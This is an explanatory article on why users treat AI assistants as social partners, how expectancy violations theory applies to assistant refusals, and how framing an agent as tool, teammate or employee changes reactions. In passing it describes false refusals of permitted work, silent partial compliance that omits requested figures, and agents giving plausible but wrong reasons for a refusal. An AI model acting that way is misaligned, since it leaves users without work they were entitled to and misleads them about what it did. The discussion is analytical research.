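# AI assistants as social partners: what users expect and how they react to refusals

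## How people come to treat an AI assistant as a social partner

An AI assistant is a conversational program built on a large language model, a system that has learned to produce language from large amounts of text. The term covers chatbots such as ChatGPT and agents, which carry out tasks like editing files or sending email. People talk to these programs much as they talk to each other, and many companies encourage this by presenting an assistant as a helper, a teammate or an employee. Psychologists and communication researchers have studied this habit since the early 1990s, long before today's chatbots. It matters most when an assistant does less than a user expected, because the user's reaction depends partly on what they took the assistant to be.

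A company might introduce an AI agent as the newest member of its reporting team, with a first name and a friendly manner. An office worker asks it to finish a quarterly report. The agent writes the sections on revenue and costs, then says it can't help with the section on staff departures.

The agent's name, role and manner make up its social framing. They help shape the worker's mental model, her working idea of what the agent is, what it can do and why it acts as it does. If she thinks of it as a junior colleague, she probably expects it to finish what it starts. The difference between that expectation and what happened is an expectation violation, a term that also covers pleasant surprises. If she then supposes that the agent is being squeamish or difficult, she is anthropomorphizing it, which means attributing human traits, intentions or feelings to something nonhuman.

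She has run into a refusal. An assistant refuses when it declines all or part of a request, either because it cannot do it or because it will not. If the agent had written the section but got the numbers wrong, that would be a failure instead. If the agent's rules allow the section, this is a false refusal. Partial compliance is harder to notice. The agent would write a general paragraph about staff turnover and leave out the figures she asked for without saying so. The agent may also be in a restricted mode, in which it does less than it normally would for one message, a conversation or an account. In some restricted modes, the system uses a fallback, passing a flagged request to a different, usually less capable, model.

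Not all researchers draw these lines in the same place. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied people who use language models for mental health support. It defines a refusal as any case in which a model fails, openly or not, to engage with a request as the context led the user to expect. By that definition, the vague paragraph about staff turnover is also a refusal.

The worker cannot easily tell what produced the refusal she received. The model itself may have generated it, since developers train language models to decline certain requests. A separate classifier, a program that checks requests or replies for forbidden content, may have replaced the answer with a stock message. Her company may have instructed the agent to avoid personnel matters, or never given it access to the records. Or her subscription or an administrator's setting may limit her account. All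 four can produce the same message, yet they call for different responses. Rewording the request might help if the model misread it, but it won't give the agent access to the records. Users have to guess. One person whom Tang and colleagues interviewed was sure that blunt refusals came from the company, not the main system. Another found gentler refusals harder to spot because they appeared inside paragraphs that seemed to continue the conversation.

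### Computers as social actors

The classic explanation of why people treat programs socially comes from Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford University. In *Computers Are Social Actors*, Nass (1992) described experiments in which people who knew computers well still judged them by social rules, such as the rule that praise from others is more believable than self-praise. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) generalized this, writing that people's dealings with computers, television and new media are "fundamentally social and natural" and that thinking about the tendency does not make it go away.

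In the best-known of the experiments, from 1994, Nass and his colleagues tested whether people are polite to computers. People tend to give a kinder opinion of someone when that person asks for it than when a third party does. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes the procedure (CASA stands for "computers are social actors"). A desktop computer showed each student 20 facts about American culture and then gave a 12-question test. It told every student that the same eight answers were right, and it praised its own teaching. The student then rated the computer on a list of adjectives such as "helpful" and "friendly". Ten students did this on the same machine, ten on an identical machine in another room and ten on paper. To keep humanlike cues to a minimum, the experimenters gave the computer no face or voice and had it refer to itself as "this computer",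 never as "I". The average rating was still higher on the same machine (5.6) than on the other one (4.5).

Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995) reported in *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, a study of 48 people, that a few cues are enough to give a computer a "personality", and that users respond to it as they would to a similar human one. *Talking body* reviews other studies in which people preferred computers that flattered them, applied gender stereotypes to computers, and rated a computer more favourably when the experimenters had labelled it a teammate.

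*Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) developed the account into its mature form, arguing that people apply social rules "mindlessly". A cue such as language or turn-taking sets off a well-practised routine, and the person does not stop to ask whether it fits. Nobody has to believe that the machine is a person. Nass and Moon argued that anthropomorphism could not explain the results, although Nass had used that word for them in 1992. By 2000 they reserved it for a conscious belief that a thing has human characteristics, which experienced computer users did not hold.

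Reeves and Nass also argued that the effect should last, because human brains evolved in a world where only living things behaved socially and a few decades of computing cannot have changed them. Experience, age and education should therefore make no difference. It took almost thirty years for anyone to test this prediction by repeating the original experiment.

Heyselaar repeated the experiment in 2022 with 132 participants at Radboud University in the Netherlands, using the original scripts but leaving out the paper questionnaire. The average rating was 5.7 on both the same computer and the other one. The replication had an 80 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, and the original effect, which rested on a comparison of 20 people, was very large. The replication could still have missed a small effect. Heyselaar also suggests that participants may have been polite to both computers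 because people now take it for granted that machines share data over the internet.

Other attempts have also failed to support the strong claim. *Are People Polite to Computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) argued that people are polite to computer interviewers, but when Leichtmann and Nitsch looked for the equivalent effect with robots in 2020, their data did not support it. In *One size fits all?*, people acted less considerately towards robots than towards other people, even after the researchers adapted the task to suit robots. Age also seems to matter. *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* reports no social response to computers among people aged 18 to 29 and a clear one among those aged 43 to 51. The preprint attributes this to familiarity, which is plausible, but comparing age groups at a single time cannot separate familiarity from other differences between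 generations.

The implications for AI assistants are less clear. Heyselaar thinks the effect depends on the technology being new and will fade for chatbots as it did for desktop computers. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that the original account will hold for language models, at least for now, because they are still new and give much stronger social cues than a machine that calls itself "this computer". The evidence from chatbots falls between these two views. In *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions*, which repeats a 2019 experiment, a conversational, humanlike style still increased users' sense of dealing with someone, but the effects were generally smaller than before. People also treat assistants somewhat differently from other people. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) cites work by Lazebnik and colleagues in which users' politeness towards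 AI wore off during an interaction, and did so faster than between humans.

Findings like these have led some researchers to revise the account. In one version, summarized in *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust*, people who spend a lot of time with machines gradually develop separate social habits for them and stop applying the ones they use with people. *Social robots as depictions of social agents* proposes instead that people treat a social robot as a depiction of an agent, roughly as an audience treats a puppet, responding to the character while knowing what it is made of.

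Many people behave socially, to varying degrees, towards a program that converses fluently, even if they do not believe it is a person. The stronger claim, that everyone responds socially to every computer, automatically and forever, has not held up.

### When people anthropomorphize

In 2007, the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo published the most influential theory of why the tendency to anthropomorphize varies across people and situations. It names three factors, which they called elicited agent knowledge, effectance motivation and sociality motivation.

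Elicited agent knowledge is what a person already knows about agents, especially humans. People know humans best, so they start from that knowledge when they reason about something unfamiliar, particularly if it resembles a human. An agent that writes fluent English under a first name encourages people to reason about it as if it were human. Effectance motivation is the wish to understand and predict one's surroundings. Treating a puzzling thing as though it had intentions is a quick way to predict what it will do. Sociality motivation is the need for company, and the theory predicts that lonely people will find human qualities in things more readily than people with plenty of company.

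Nass and his colleagues argue that the machine triggers the social response, and that anyone will respond if it gives the right cues. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo attribute much of the effect to the user and the situation, so the same agent may seem like a colleague to one user and a tool to another. Differences between age groups are therefore easier to explain with their three-factor theory than with the media equation. Their theory also addresses a different question, how people come to attribute human characteristics to something, whereas Nass and Moon were explaining behaviour that they thought happened without any such attribution.

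The theory may also help explain how people react to refusals, although it was not developed for that purpose. The office worker has no reason to wonder about the agent's motives when it delivers a complete report, but she does when the report stops at the section on staff departures with no explanation. If effectance motivation works as the theory describes, an unexplained refusal is one of the moments when she is most likely to start thinking of the agent as someone with reasons of its own.

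The theory leaves fairly open which features of a machine lead people to treat it socially, though later research has partly filled this gap. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) lists typical cues in today's assistants: first-person pronouns, verbs such as "I think" and "I understand", expressions of feeling, names, voices and avatars. It also describes a 2025 meta-analysis by Klein, which pooled experiments on humanlike cues in text chat and found a small positive effect on users' social responses, including rapport, trust and behaviour. The size of the effect depended on the kind of cue and task.

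### Politeness, traits and minds

Much confusion in this field comes from treating three things as one. A person can be polite to a program by saying please and thank you, attribute traits to it by calling it friendly, stubborn or helpful, or believe that it has a mind. Each can occur without the next. *Anthropomorphism of computers* reports an experiment that tried to separate them using a health website. The researchers varied whether the site had a humanlike character and how interactive it was. They looked for both deliberate judgements that the site was human and unreflective ratings of it in human terms, and found evidence of the unreflective kind.

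Interviews with users of current assistants show the same separation, sometimes within a single sentence. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students at an American university for *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*. By their count, 28 students described language models as tools, 25 described them in humanlike terms, and 20 switched between the two. One doctoral student said the model could not be trusted because it was a mathematical framework that strings words together by probability, but also called it "he", thanked it, and felt bad about having been rude to it over a recipe. Another, fed up with repeated coding errors, pleaded with the model to stop, then immediately added that it was not human and had no consciousness. Viana and colleagues think the switching is useful because seeing the model as a tool keeps students' expectations realistic, while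 treating it as humanlike makes the tedious work of correcting it easier to bear.

Refusals make the distinction harder to maintain, because they can hurt. U3, a participant in Tang and colleagues' study, thought of the assistant as a tool and asked it for help during an online argument. It refused. U3 knew that this was "just the machine with safety protocols" but still felt "kind of betrayed", because the assistant was supposed to be on U3's side.

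U3 expected an ally to help in a fight and felt betrayed when the assistant refused. That feeling did not depend on U3 first deciding whether the assistant had a mind. A second participant, U2, was angry because he thought a friend should be willing to talk about anything. He said the idea of ChatGPT as a friend came from newspaper articles and the people around him.

U3 complained of disloyalty, which frustration at a blocked goal does not quite explain, since people who swear at a printer don't accuse it of being disloyal. It is harder to rule out that "betrayed" was a figure of speech. Tang and colleagues interviewed only six users, who were recalling their reactions afterward, and an interview cannot show how strong a feeling was at the time. Such cases show that the combination exists, but not how common it is. People who rely on an assistant for emotional support may be more prone to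 it than the office worker.

If the role-based interpretation is right, reminding users that they are talking to a program won't change what people like U3 expect from the assistant's role. They already know it is a program, and in these interviews the role was the source of the hurt.

### Measuring anthropomorphism

Because the three things can occur separately, it matters which of them a given measure captures. The most common instrument is a set of questionnaires called Godspeed, which roboticists developed in 2009. On its anthropomorphism scale, people rate a machine on five-point scales between pairs of opposing words. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a version for chatbots with four pairs: fake and natural, machine-like and human-like, unconscious and conscious, artificial and lifelike. It omits a fifth pair that only makes sense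 for a machine with a body. Researchers still rely on the scale, and *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) applies it to AI companions. Its obvious weakness here is that a user can find a chatbot's style perfectly natural and be certain that it is unconscious, and averaging the four items obscures that difference.

The Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire asks more directly about beliefs about minds. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) explains that it measures a person's general tendency to anthropomorphize by asking whether various non-human things have consciousness, free will, emotions and intentions. Etzrodt and Engesser instead designed a scale on which people could place voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa anywhere between a thing and a person.

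All of these depend on what people are willing to say about themselves, and few adults will tick a box to say that software has feelings. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, tried to get around this by asking Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ...". They collected nearly 12,000 usable metaphors between May 2023 and August 2024 and scored each one with a method called AnthroScore. The method hides the word "AI" in a sentence and has a language model estimate which pronoun would fit in the gap. The score is the logarithm of a ratio:

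A = log [ (P(he) + P(she)) / P(it) ]

A score above zero means that a human pronoun is more likely to fit. "AI is a teacher" scores above zero because "he is a teacher" is a far more natural sentence than "it is a teacher". The score measures how people picture AI, which may differ from what they believe about it. Someone who compares AI to a teacher may only mean that it explains things well.

Tools and brains were the most common comparisons, at about 10 percent each, followed by search engines at 9 percent and assistants at 8 percent. Only 2 percent of the metaphors compared AI to a friend. Over the period, the share of humanlike metaphors rose by 34 percent and the warmth of the metaphors by 41 percent, while the competence they implied fell by 8 percent. Cheng and colleagues' data end in August 2024, before the arrival of the agents that now do much of people's office work.

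More recent studies suggest that few people outright believe chatbots have minds, at least when asked directly. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), participants rated whether chatbots have a mind of their own, intentions, desires, consciousness and similar traits. The average was 2.39 on a seven-point scale, well below the midpoint of 4, though the paper calls it moderate. In their written comments, only about 3 percent described chatbots as somewhat humanlike.

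Design can make people more likely to see an assistant as humanlike. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 3,500 people in ten countries hold open-ended conversations with a chatbot whose humanlikeness the researchers varied. The more humanlike versions increased anthropomorphism in every country. They did not reliably increase trust or engagement, and a design choice that raised trust in one country could lower it in another. These results are a good reason not to treat anthropomorphism as a measure of trust, and not to assume that a humanlike assistant will have the same effect everywhere.

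Presentation can matter even before a conversation starts. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports an experiment in which people watched a few minutes of video about language models and then rated them on 40 mental capacities. Presenting the models as companions changed the ratings. Changing the wording alone seems to do much less. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave Americans seven or eight pages of articles about AI, with or without phrases such as "how they think and make the decisions they do". Among the 718 people analyzed who read these versions, the humanlike wording made little or no difference to their views on who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, or whether it will replace workers. A separate group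 read articles warning of catastrophe, and their views did shift, so the experiment could detect a change. The two results are compatible because Hou and colleagues asked about AI's place in society rather than its mental capacities, and their participants read about AI systems without being offered one in a particular role.

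## Expectation violation: when an assistant does less than the user expected

The office worker whose agent stopped at the section on staff departures still got most of a report. A colleague who had hoped for little more than a table of figures might have been delighted with it. Two theories may explain why their reactions would differ, one from research on how people communicate and the other from research on how consumers judge what they buy.

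### Burgoon's theory

In the 1970s, Judee Burgoon, a communication scholar at the University of Arizona, began studying how people react when someone stands closer or farther away than they expected. She suspected that people sometimes do better by ignoring the usual advice to respect the other person's sense of distance. She later extended the idea to touch, eye contact and what people say to each other, and it became expectancy violations theory. The textbook chapter *Expectancy Violations Theory* explains the current version.

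Burgoon uses "expectation" to mean a forecast of what will happen, which may differ from what the person wants. People base this forecast on the setting, their relationship with the other party and what they know about that party. The office worker might base theirs on the agent's introduction as a team member and the reports it has written before.

Small departures from what people expect of each other hardly matter, but a larger one draws their attention to whoever caused it and to what it might mean. Something similar seems to happen with chatbots. In *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots* (Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues, 2023), 40 people talked to an early chatbot built on a language model. They were most interested in an explanation when a reply made no sense, changed the subject awkwardly or got a fact wrong.

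Next, the person works out what the departure means and whether it is good or bad, which Burgoon calls the violation's valence. If the meaning is unclear, people judge it by how much they value the other party, including its power to reward or punish them later. "I can't help with that" is unclear in this way. Someone who has found the assistant useful for months may assume it has a good reason, while someone who already dislikes it may take the refusal as further proof that it is useless.

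The theory's most distinctive claim is that good treatment does more good, and bad treatment more harm, when the person didn't expect it. Burgoon found some support for the first half of this claim in marriages. People who had about as much intimate conversation with their partner as they expected were moderately satisfied, and those who had more than they expected were highly satisfied. But the second group may have been happier simply because they had more good conversations, whatever they had expected.

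Crossing expectation with valence gives four cases, shown here with the reporting agent.

| | Welcome | Unwelcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected** | Positive confirmation: the agent writes the section on costs correctly, as it does every quarter. | Negative confirmation: the worker knows that the agent has no access to staff records. She asks anyway, and it declines. |
| **Unexpected** | Positive violation: the agent points out that the revenue figures count one sale twice, although nobody asked it to check. | Negative violation: the agent declines to write the section on staff departures, which it wrote last quarter. |

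Most refusals belong in the right-hand column, but some don't. If the agent declined to email the report because someone had accidentally attached everyone's salaries, the worker would probably be surprised and grateful.

### The gap between performance and expectation

Consumer researchers reached a similar idea separately. In two papers from 1977 and 1980, the marketing scholar Richard Oliver developed what is now known as the expectation-confirmation model. It holds that satisfaction depends on how well a product performed and on the difference between that performance and what the buyer expected. A simple version is:

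S = P + w(P − E)

Here S is satisfaction, P is performance as the user perceives it, E is what the user expected, and w is how much the difference matters.

In an example with invented numbers, two users ask an assistant the same question and get the same answer, worth 5 on a seven-point scale. Ana expected a 6 and Ben expected a 3. If w, the weight given to the gap between the answer and the expectation, is 0.5, Ana's satisfaction is 5 + 0.5 × (5 − 6) = 4.5, and Ben's is 5 + 0.5 × (5 − 3) = 6. Ben is more satisfied because he expected less. Psychologists call this effect contrast, because the user judges the answer against the expectation and exaggerates the difference.

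Expectations can also have the opposite effect. In assimilation, a person's judgement shifts towards what they expected, so someone who expects a good answer perceives it as better than they otherwise would. Suppose each user's perception of the answer moves a quarter of the way from its true value towards what they expected. Ana now perceives a 5.25 and Ben a 4.5. If nothing else affected their satisfaction, Ana would be happier than Ben.

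Both effects can operate at once. When they do, the perceived values replace the 5 in the formula, giving Ana about 4.9 and Ben 5.25. Ben is still happier, but by much less. If perception moved a third of the way instead, the two effects would cancel and both users would score 5. With any larger shift, Ana would be happier than Ben.

When describing an assistant, companies should promise less than it can deliver if users contrast its performance with their expectations, and more if users assimilate it to them. Khadpe and colleagues introduced the same chatbot through different metaphors and found contrast for competence. A common proposal is that people assimilate small or ambiguous differences and contrast large, obvious ones. If that is right, an open refusal leaves little room for assimilation, because it is hard to mistake for a good answer. Partial compliance leaves more room, since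 a worker who trusts the agent may read its vague paragraph about staff turnover and think it has done the job.

### Tests on conversational agents

*Application of Expectancy Violations Theory* (Burgoon, Bonito and colleagues, 2016) tested Burgoon's own theory on people making decisions with either a human partner or an embodied agent, a program represented by a humanlike character. Participants found agents that exceeded their expectations more attractive to work with than any other partner, including the humans. They also felt more connected to the agents they evaluated favourably, felt better understood by them and thought them more dependable.

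The theory's prediction about unpleasant surprises had less support than its prediction about pleasant ones. People seemed to enjoy a good partner more when they hadn't expected it to be good, but agents that disappointed people unexpectedly produced no worse results than agents that disappointed them as expected.

Evidence from real conversations supports the same conclusion, though weakly. In *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) analyzed 10,536 messages that 36 American undergraduates exchanged with ChatGPT between December 2022 and January 2024. They sorted the messages into 42 kinds and tested which kinds predicted how much a student would use ChatGPT the following week. Messages in which ChatGPT stated a limitation, such as having no access to current events, predicted a drop in use (a coefficient of −12.0). So did wrong or inconsistent answers (−9.4).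 Ammari and colleagues class the wrong answers as surprises but the stated limitations as expected, because students saw the limitations so often and in such similar words. On that reading, expected disappointments predicted about as large a drop in use as unexpected ones.

Some students dealt with these limitations without much trouble. One asked ChatGPT why it was qualified to be a community assistant in a student residence, and it replied that it had no personal qualifications. The student rephrased the question as a request for advice and got a usable answer. Another asked it to compare two pages of a colouring book, learned that it could not see images, replied "dumbass" and left. Ammari and colleagues did not ask the students what they had expected but inferred it from what they wrote next, so some of the limitations classed as expected may have surprised the students.

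An experiment with a different kind of chatbot found that surprise does make disappointment worse. *When a Chatbot Disappoints You* (Rheu, Dai and colleagues) introduced an emotional support chatbot to participants as either an expert or a non-expert. The chatbot then gave either replies that responded to what participants had said or generic ones. Responsive replies did better under both labels. When the replies were generic, participants evaluated the "expert" worse than the "non-expert" and felt that it had done less to validate their emotions.

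The two experiments differ in setting, which may explain why their results conflict. Someone looking for comfort may mind a generic reply more than someone working through a decision. People also tend to think that an expert owes them a proper answer, so the word "expert" may have made participants react to a broken obligation as well as to a surprise.

Grimes, Schuetzler and Giboney (2021), in *Mental models and expectation violations in conversational AI interactions*, separated expectation from performance more directly. They told some of their 175 participants that they were talking to a conversational agent and others that they were talking to a human. Everyone actually talked to an agent, which had either high or low conversational skill. Participants' prior beliefs affected how they evaluated the agent, beyond the effect of its performance. This is good evidence that people don't judge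 an assistant only by what it does. It does not settle whether a company should raise or lower expectations, because contrast and assimilation both predict that prior beliefs will matter.

Telling people they are talking to a human may also change how they talk. In a 2003 experiment by Shechtman and Horowitz, people put more effort into a conversation and spoke more about the relationship when they thought their partner was human. Some of the effect that Grimes and colleagues found could therefore come from differences in the conversations.

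### Can the theory be wrong?

A sceptic might say that expectancy violations theory can explain any result after the fact. Researchers can call a surprise a negative violation if the user reacts badly and a positive one if she reacts well. If she hardly reacts, they can say that she may have expected it.

In their study of students' messages, Ammari and colleagues found that wrong answers from ChatGPT predicted less use in the following week but a longer period of use overall. They explain both findings by the attention that a surprise attracts. An error distracts the student from the task, so use falls, but it also leads the student to check and test the system, so the student keeps using it. Because this explanation can account for both a fall and a rise in use, neither finding supports it much. Students who used ChatGPT for longer may also just have had more time to run into errors. The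 model of how long students kept using ChatGPT fits 23 predictors to only 36 students, so its estimates are fragile.

The best defence of the theory is that Burgoon revised it when it proved wrong. *Expectancy Violations Theory* applies the original version to four students who had each made a request of its author from an unexpected distance. That version correctly predicted his response to only one of them, and it did little better in Burgoon's first controlled experiments. She abandoned her early concept of an invisible "threat threshold" around the body when repeated experiments failed to find it. She also stopped treating arousal, the heightened alertness that follows a surprise, as necessary for the surprise to have effects. However, the current version is less likely to be wrong partly because it claims less. In her own summary, Burgoon says that violations "may" distract people and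 that the value of the communicator "can be" important.

To test the theory, researchers have to measure what users expect, and whether they would welcome a behaviour, before it occurs. They can then compare people who were treated the same way but had different expectations. If surprise made no difference in such studies, the theory's central claim would be false. The result from Burgoon and colleagues already counts against the part of the claim about unpleasant surprises, while the result from Rheu and colleagues counts in favour of it.

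Researchers could easily test whether surprise explains why people dislike refusals. They could tell half the users in advance that an agent does not handle personnel matters, then have it refuse everyone's request in the same words. If the forewarned users reacted just as badly in a large enough study, surprise would explain little of the dislike. The theory also predicts that liking an assistant will soften the reaction to an unexplained refusal more than to one whose meaning is clear. A study that found no such difference would count against Burgoon's account of how people interpret ambiguous behaviour.

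### From Siri to language models

Luger and Sellen (2016), in *Like Having a Really bad PA*, interviewed 14 regular users of early voice assistants between November 2014 and February 2015 and found that their expectations far exceeded the assistants' abilities. Most of the users were British, and most used Apple's Siri. Half said they did not know what their assistant could do. Most started with natural sentences, then dropped words and slowed down until it understood them. When an assistant repeatedly failed at an important task, usually two to six times, they stopped trusting it with anything complicated and kept it for reminders and the weather. All of them considered it a failure when the assistant answered a request with a page of web search results, an early example of a system doing less than the user had asked.

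Nearly all the users had started by playing with the assistant, and its scripted jokes made the problem worse by suggesting an intelligence it did not have. One woman was surprised that it struggled to understand her, since "she nailed the jokes". People who knew less about technology tended to expect more, to talk about the assistant in human terms and to blame themselves when it failed. One of them made the comparison to a bad personal assistant that appears in the paper's title. Users of Google Now, which had no such personality, described it as a tool and had a more accurate idea of what it could do.

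Knowing more about the technology seemed to make failure easier to accept. Rob, a data analyst, said that errors did not really annoy him because he assumed the assistant would make them. He also understood why speech recognition was hard, which may have mattered more than expecting errors. Another user, Emily, said that the product had improved but still met neither her original expectations nor her lowered ones.

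Siri in 2015 could tell a joke and then fail to understand a follow-up question about tomorrow's weather. Current assistants understand ordinary sentences and remember what the user said earlier, so people no longer need to speak in keywords. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes how a few natural-sounding replies are enough for people to form beliefs about what a language model knows and can do.

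Users' ideas about AI assistants are still often wrong. *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search* (2025) reports that most participants understood AI search tools too abstractly to make sense of a particular search, and that many had inaccurate or incomplete mental models. The biggest change is probably in the cause of users' disappointment. In 2015, users could blame the microphone when a phone misheard their request. A user whose assistant now explains a long contract but declines a simple question about medication has good reason to think it could have answered.

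### What an assistant will do and what it should do

"I expected it to help" can express a prediction that the assistant would help or a judgement that it should have. Philosophers and psychologists call the second a normative expectation. Burgoon uses "expectancy" only for predictions. In her theory, a user's view of what the assistant should do matters later, when it helps determine whether a departure from the prediction seems good or bad.

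A refusal can go against what a user predicts the assistant will do without going against what she thinks it should do, or the reverse. After the agent has refused for three quarters, the office worker may predict that it will decline to write about staff departures and still think that a reporting agent ought to do it. Or she may be surprised when it declines to say which of her colleagues left because of illness, then decide on reflection that it was right. U2, the man in Tang and colleagues' interviews who thought that a friend should be willing to talk about anything, was complaining that the assistant hadn't done what it should. A warning that it avoided certain subjects would have made its refusal less surprising to him, but probably not more acceptable.

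This may be why expected disappointments sometimes hurt as much as unexpected ones. If much of the damage comes from feeling that the assistant should have helped, knowing in advance that it won't removes only the surprise. Neither Burgoon and colleagues' result nor the student data can confirm this, but researchers could easily check it by asking users, before they make a request, whether they think the assistant will help and whether it should.

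The remedies differ too. When a prediction is wrong, the user needs better information, ideally before she spends an hour on the task. The company could list what the agent does not handle or tell her when its limits change. The chatbot in Behrooz and colleagues' study explained some of its limits in system messages, which users could tell apart from its own replies. For example, when a safety filter stopped a topic, a system message gave the reason. One participant compared these messages to a games console explaining its controls to a new player.

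In *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search*, showing people how the search tool worked stabilized expectation violation but lowered their satisfaction. The explanations made the system easier to interpret only for people who started with more complete mental models. A company that judged such explanations by satisfaction alone might remove them, even though users need to know what a tool can do in order to plan their work.

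When a user thinks the assistant should have helped, information about its limits is not enough. Sometimes she is right. If the agent's rules allow the section on staff departures, the company should fix the mistaken refusal, since warning her to expect it would treat the mistake as policy. If the refusal is correct, she needs a reason she could accept, or someone in the company who can review the decision. Sometimes no reason will satisfy the user. A man who wants his former partner's new address may sincerely believe that a good assistant would find it for him, but the assistant should still refuse.

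## Tool, teammate or employee: how the assigned role changes what users expect

Users judge what an assistant should have done partly by the role they think it has. People don't generally expect an explanation from a spreadsheet when a formula fails, but most would want one from a colleague who left a section out of a report. Companies can introduce the same software as a tool, a teammate or an employee, and each role gives users different grounds for complaint.

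A tool either works or breaks, and its user is responsible for the result. A carpenter, for example, is responsible for a crooked shelf whichever saw he used. A teammate has reasons, which other people can ask about and dispute. A good teammate also warns the others when they can't deliver, and answers for their own mistakes. An employee has the same obligations, and also has a manager who can give instructions, check the work and discipline them if it is bad.

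### The same refusal under each role

Suppose the office worker's reporting agent replies, "I can't help with the section on staff departures." How she interprets this refusal probably depends on how her company has presented the agent.

| | Tool | Teammate | Employee she supervises |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the refusal seems to be** | A fault or a missing feature | A decision, made for a reason | A decision that she may be able to overrule |
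| **What she expected beforehand** | A manual that lists what it does | A warning well before the deadline | A warning and a request for instructions |
| **What she does next** | Rewords the request, checks the settings or opens another program | Asks why and argues | Repeats the request as an order, or asks who set the agent's duties |
| **Who seems responsible for the gap in the report** | She is, or the vendor | She and the agent share it | The agent, although her company can't discipline it |

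The table is inferred from how people usually treat tools and colleagues. The main experiments on assigned roles described below measured how people rated an assistant or checked its work, not how they reacted when it refused. A label may also matter less than the table suggests. In Tang and colleagues' interviews, participant U3 already thought of the assistant as a tool, yet felt betrayed when it wouldn't help with an online argument.

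An agent can meet only some of the expectations people have of a teammate. It can warn users about its limits if its developers know them in advance. Explaining a refusal is harder. If a separate filter blocked the answer, the model that writes the explanation may have no information about why, and it may give a plausible but incorrect reason. Human colleagues can also misstate their reasons, but they are explaining a decision they made themselves.

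Arguing with the agent is useful when the refusal is based on a mistake. The worker might point out that the human resources director asked for the section, and the agent could perhaps confirm that. But an agent that gives way to any confident employee does little to protect the people whose records it holds. An agent also cannot answer for its mistakes as an employee does, since it has no job or reputation to lose.

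### Effects before and after use

*Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence that a role changes how people rate an identical assistant. The researchers studied metaphors, or short descriptions that suggest what a system does and what it is like. They drew on a theory from social psychology that people judge each other mainly on warmth and competence. For example, a toddler is warm but not competent, while a shrewd executive is competent but not warm. Online raters placed a set of metaphors on these two scales, and the researchers chose some from each combination of high and low warmth and competence.

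In the main experiment, 260 people each read a metaphor for a chatbot and then used the chatbot to compare holiday trips from Montreal to New York, Berlin and Paris and pick one. A person secretly played the chatbot without knowing which metaphor the participant had read, so any consistent difference in the ratings should come from the metaphor.

People who had read a low-competence metaphor found the chatbot more usable and were more willing to adopt it and cooperate with it. Those who had read a high-competence metaphor thought it less competent than they had expected, even though they were talking to a human. These results show the contrast effect, but the results for warmth fit assimilation. People who expected a warm chatbot rated it more highly, talked to it for longer and were more willing to cooperate.

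A second study used more metaphors along the competence scale and found that willingness to adopt the chatbot fell rapidly as the implied competence rose. In a third, Khadpe and colleagues found that potential users preferred to try systems that sounded warm and highly competent. A company that chooses such a metaphor may attract more users and then disappoint them. Khadpe and colleagues suggest that it would need to switch quickly to a more modest one.

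Calling an assistant a "teammate" or an "employee" leads users to expect competence, and "teammate" also leads them to expect some warmth. If these findings carry over, expectations of competence and warmth would have opposite effects once people start using the assistant, and it is hard to say which effect would be larger. Participants in 2020 may also have been used to weak chatbots, so the size of the effect could differ today. Better technology probably won't remove it, because it appeared when a person was playing the assistant.

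People can also infer from a role what an assistant doesn't do. Khadpe and colleagues note that people expect an administrative assistant to know their calendar but not to know unusual recipes. A specific title might therefore make some refusals less surprising. Few users would expect an "expenses assistant" to discuss a colleague's sick leave, but they could reasonably expect "your new AI teammate" to help with whatever the team is doing.

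### Managers who review an AI employee's work

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, tested the employee role on people who supervise others at work. Wiles is a professor at Boston University, and her co-authors work at the Boston Consulting Group's research institute. The team first surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Of these, 31 percent said their organization's leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23 percent said their organization lists AI agents on an organization chart or a chart of who does what. One logistics executive described an agent with a job description and performance targets as "technically an equivalent peer on your team".

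Wiles and colleagues use "AI employee" to mean an agent to which an organization has given a standard role, with access to data, defined tasks or some authority to act. It often uses the same technology as an agent that one person operates. Their example is an imaginary accounts agent called Heath Ledger, which has a job title and monthly performance reviews. It matches invoices to orders and schedules routine payments, but a human manager must give approval before any money leaves the company.

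About a week after the survey, 857 of the managers returned for an experiment, and the analysis covers the 813 who passed an attention check. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing deliberate errors. Finance managers reviewed budgets, and human resources managers reviewed job descriptions. Wiles and colleagues randomly told each manager one of three things about who had drafted the documents:

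- The manager had used an AI tool, which they had recently adopted.
- The drafter was ALEX-3, an AI employee that had joined the team six months earlier, reported to the manager and appeared on the organization chart.
- The drafter was Alex, a human employee with the same position and length of service.

The documents were identical, but the descriptions of the two AI systems differ in more than the word "employee". ALEX-3 has a name, a place on the chart and six months on the team, while the tool is new and the manager is the one who used it. The experiment tests all these differences together, so it can't show which of them matters.

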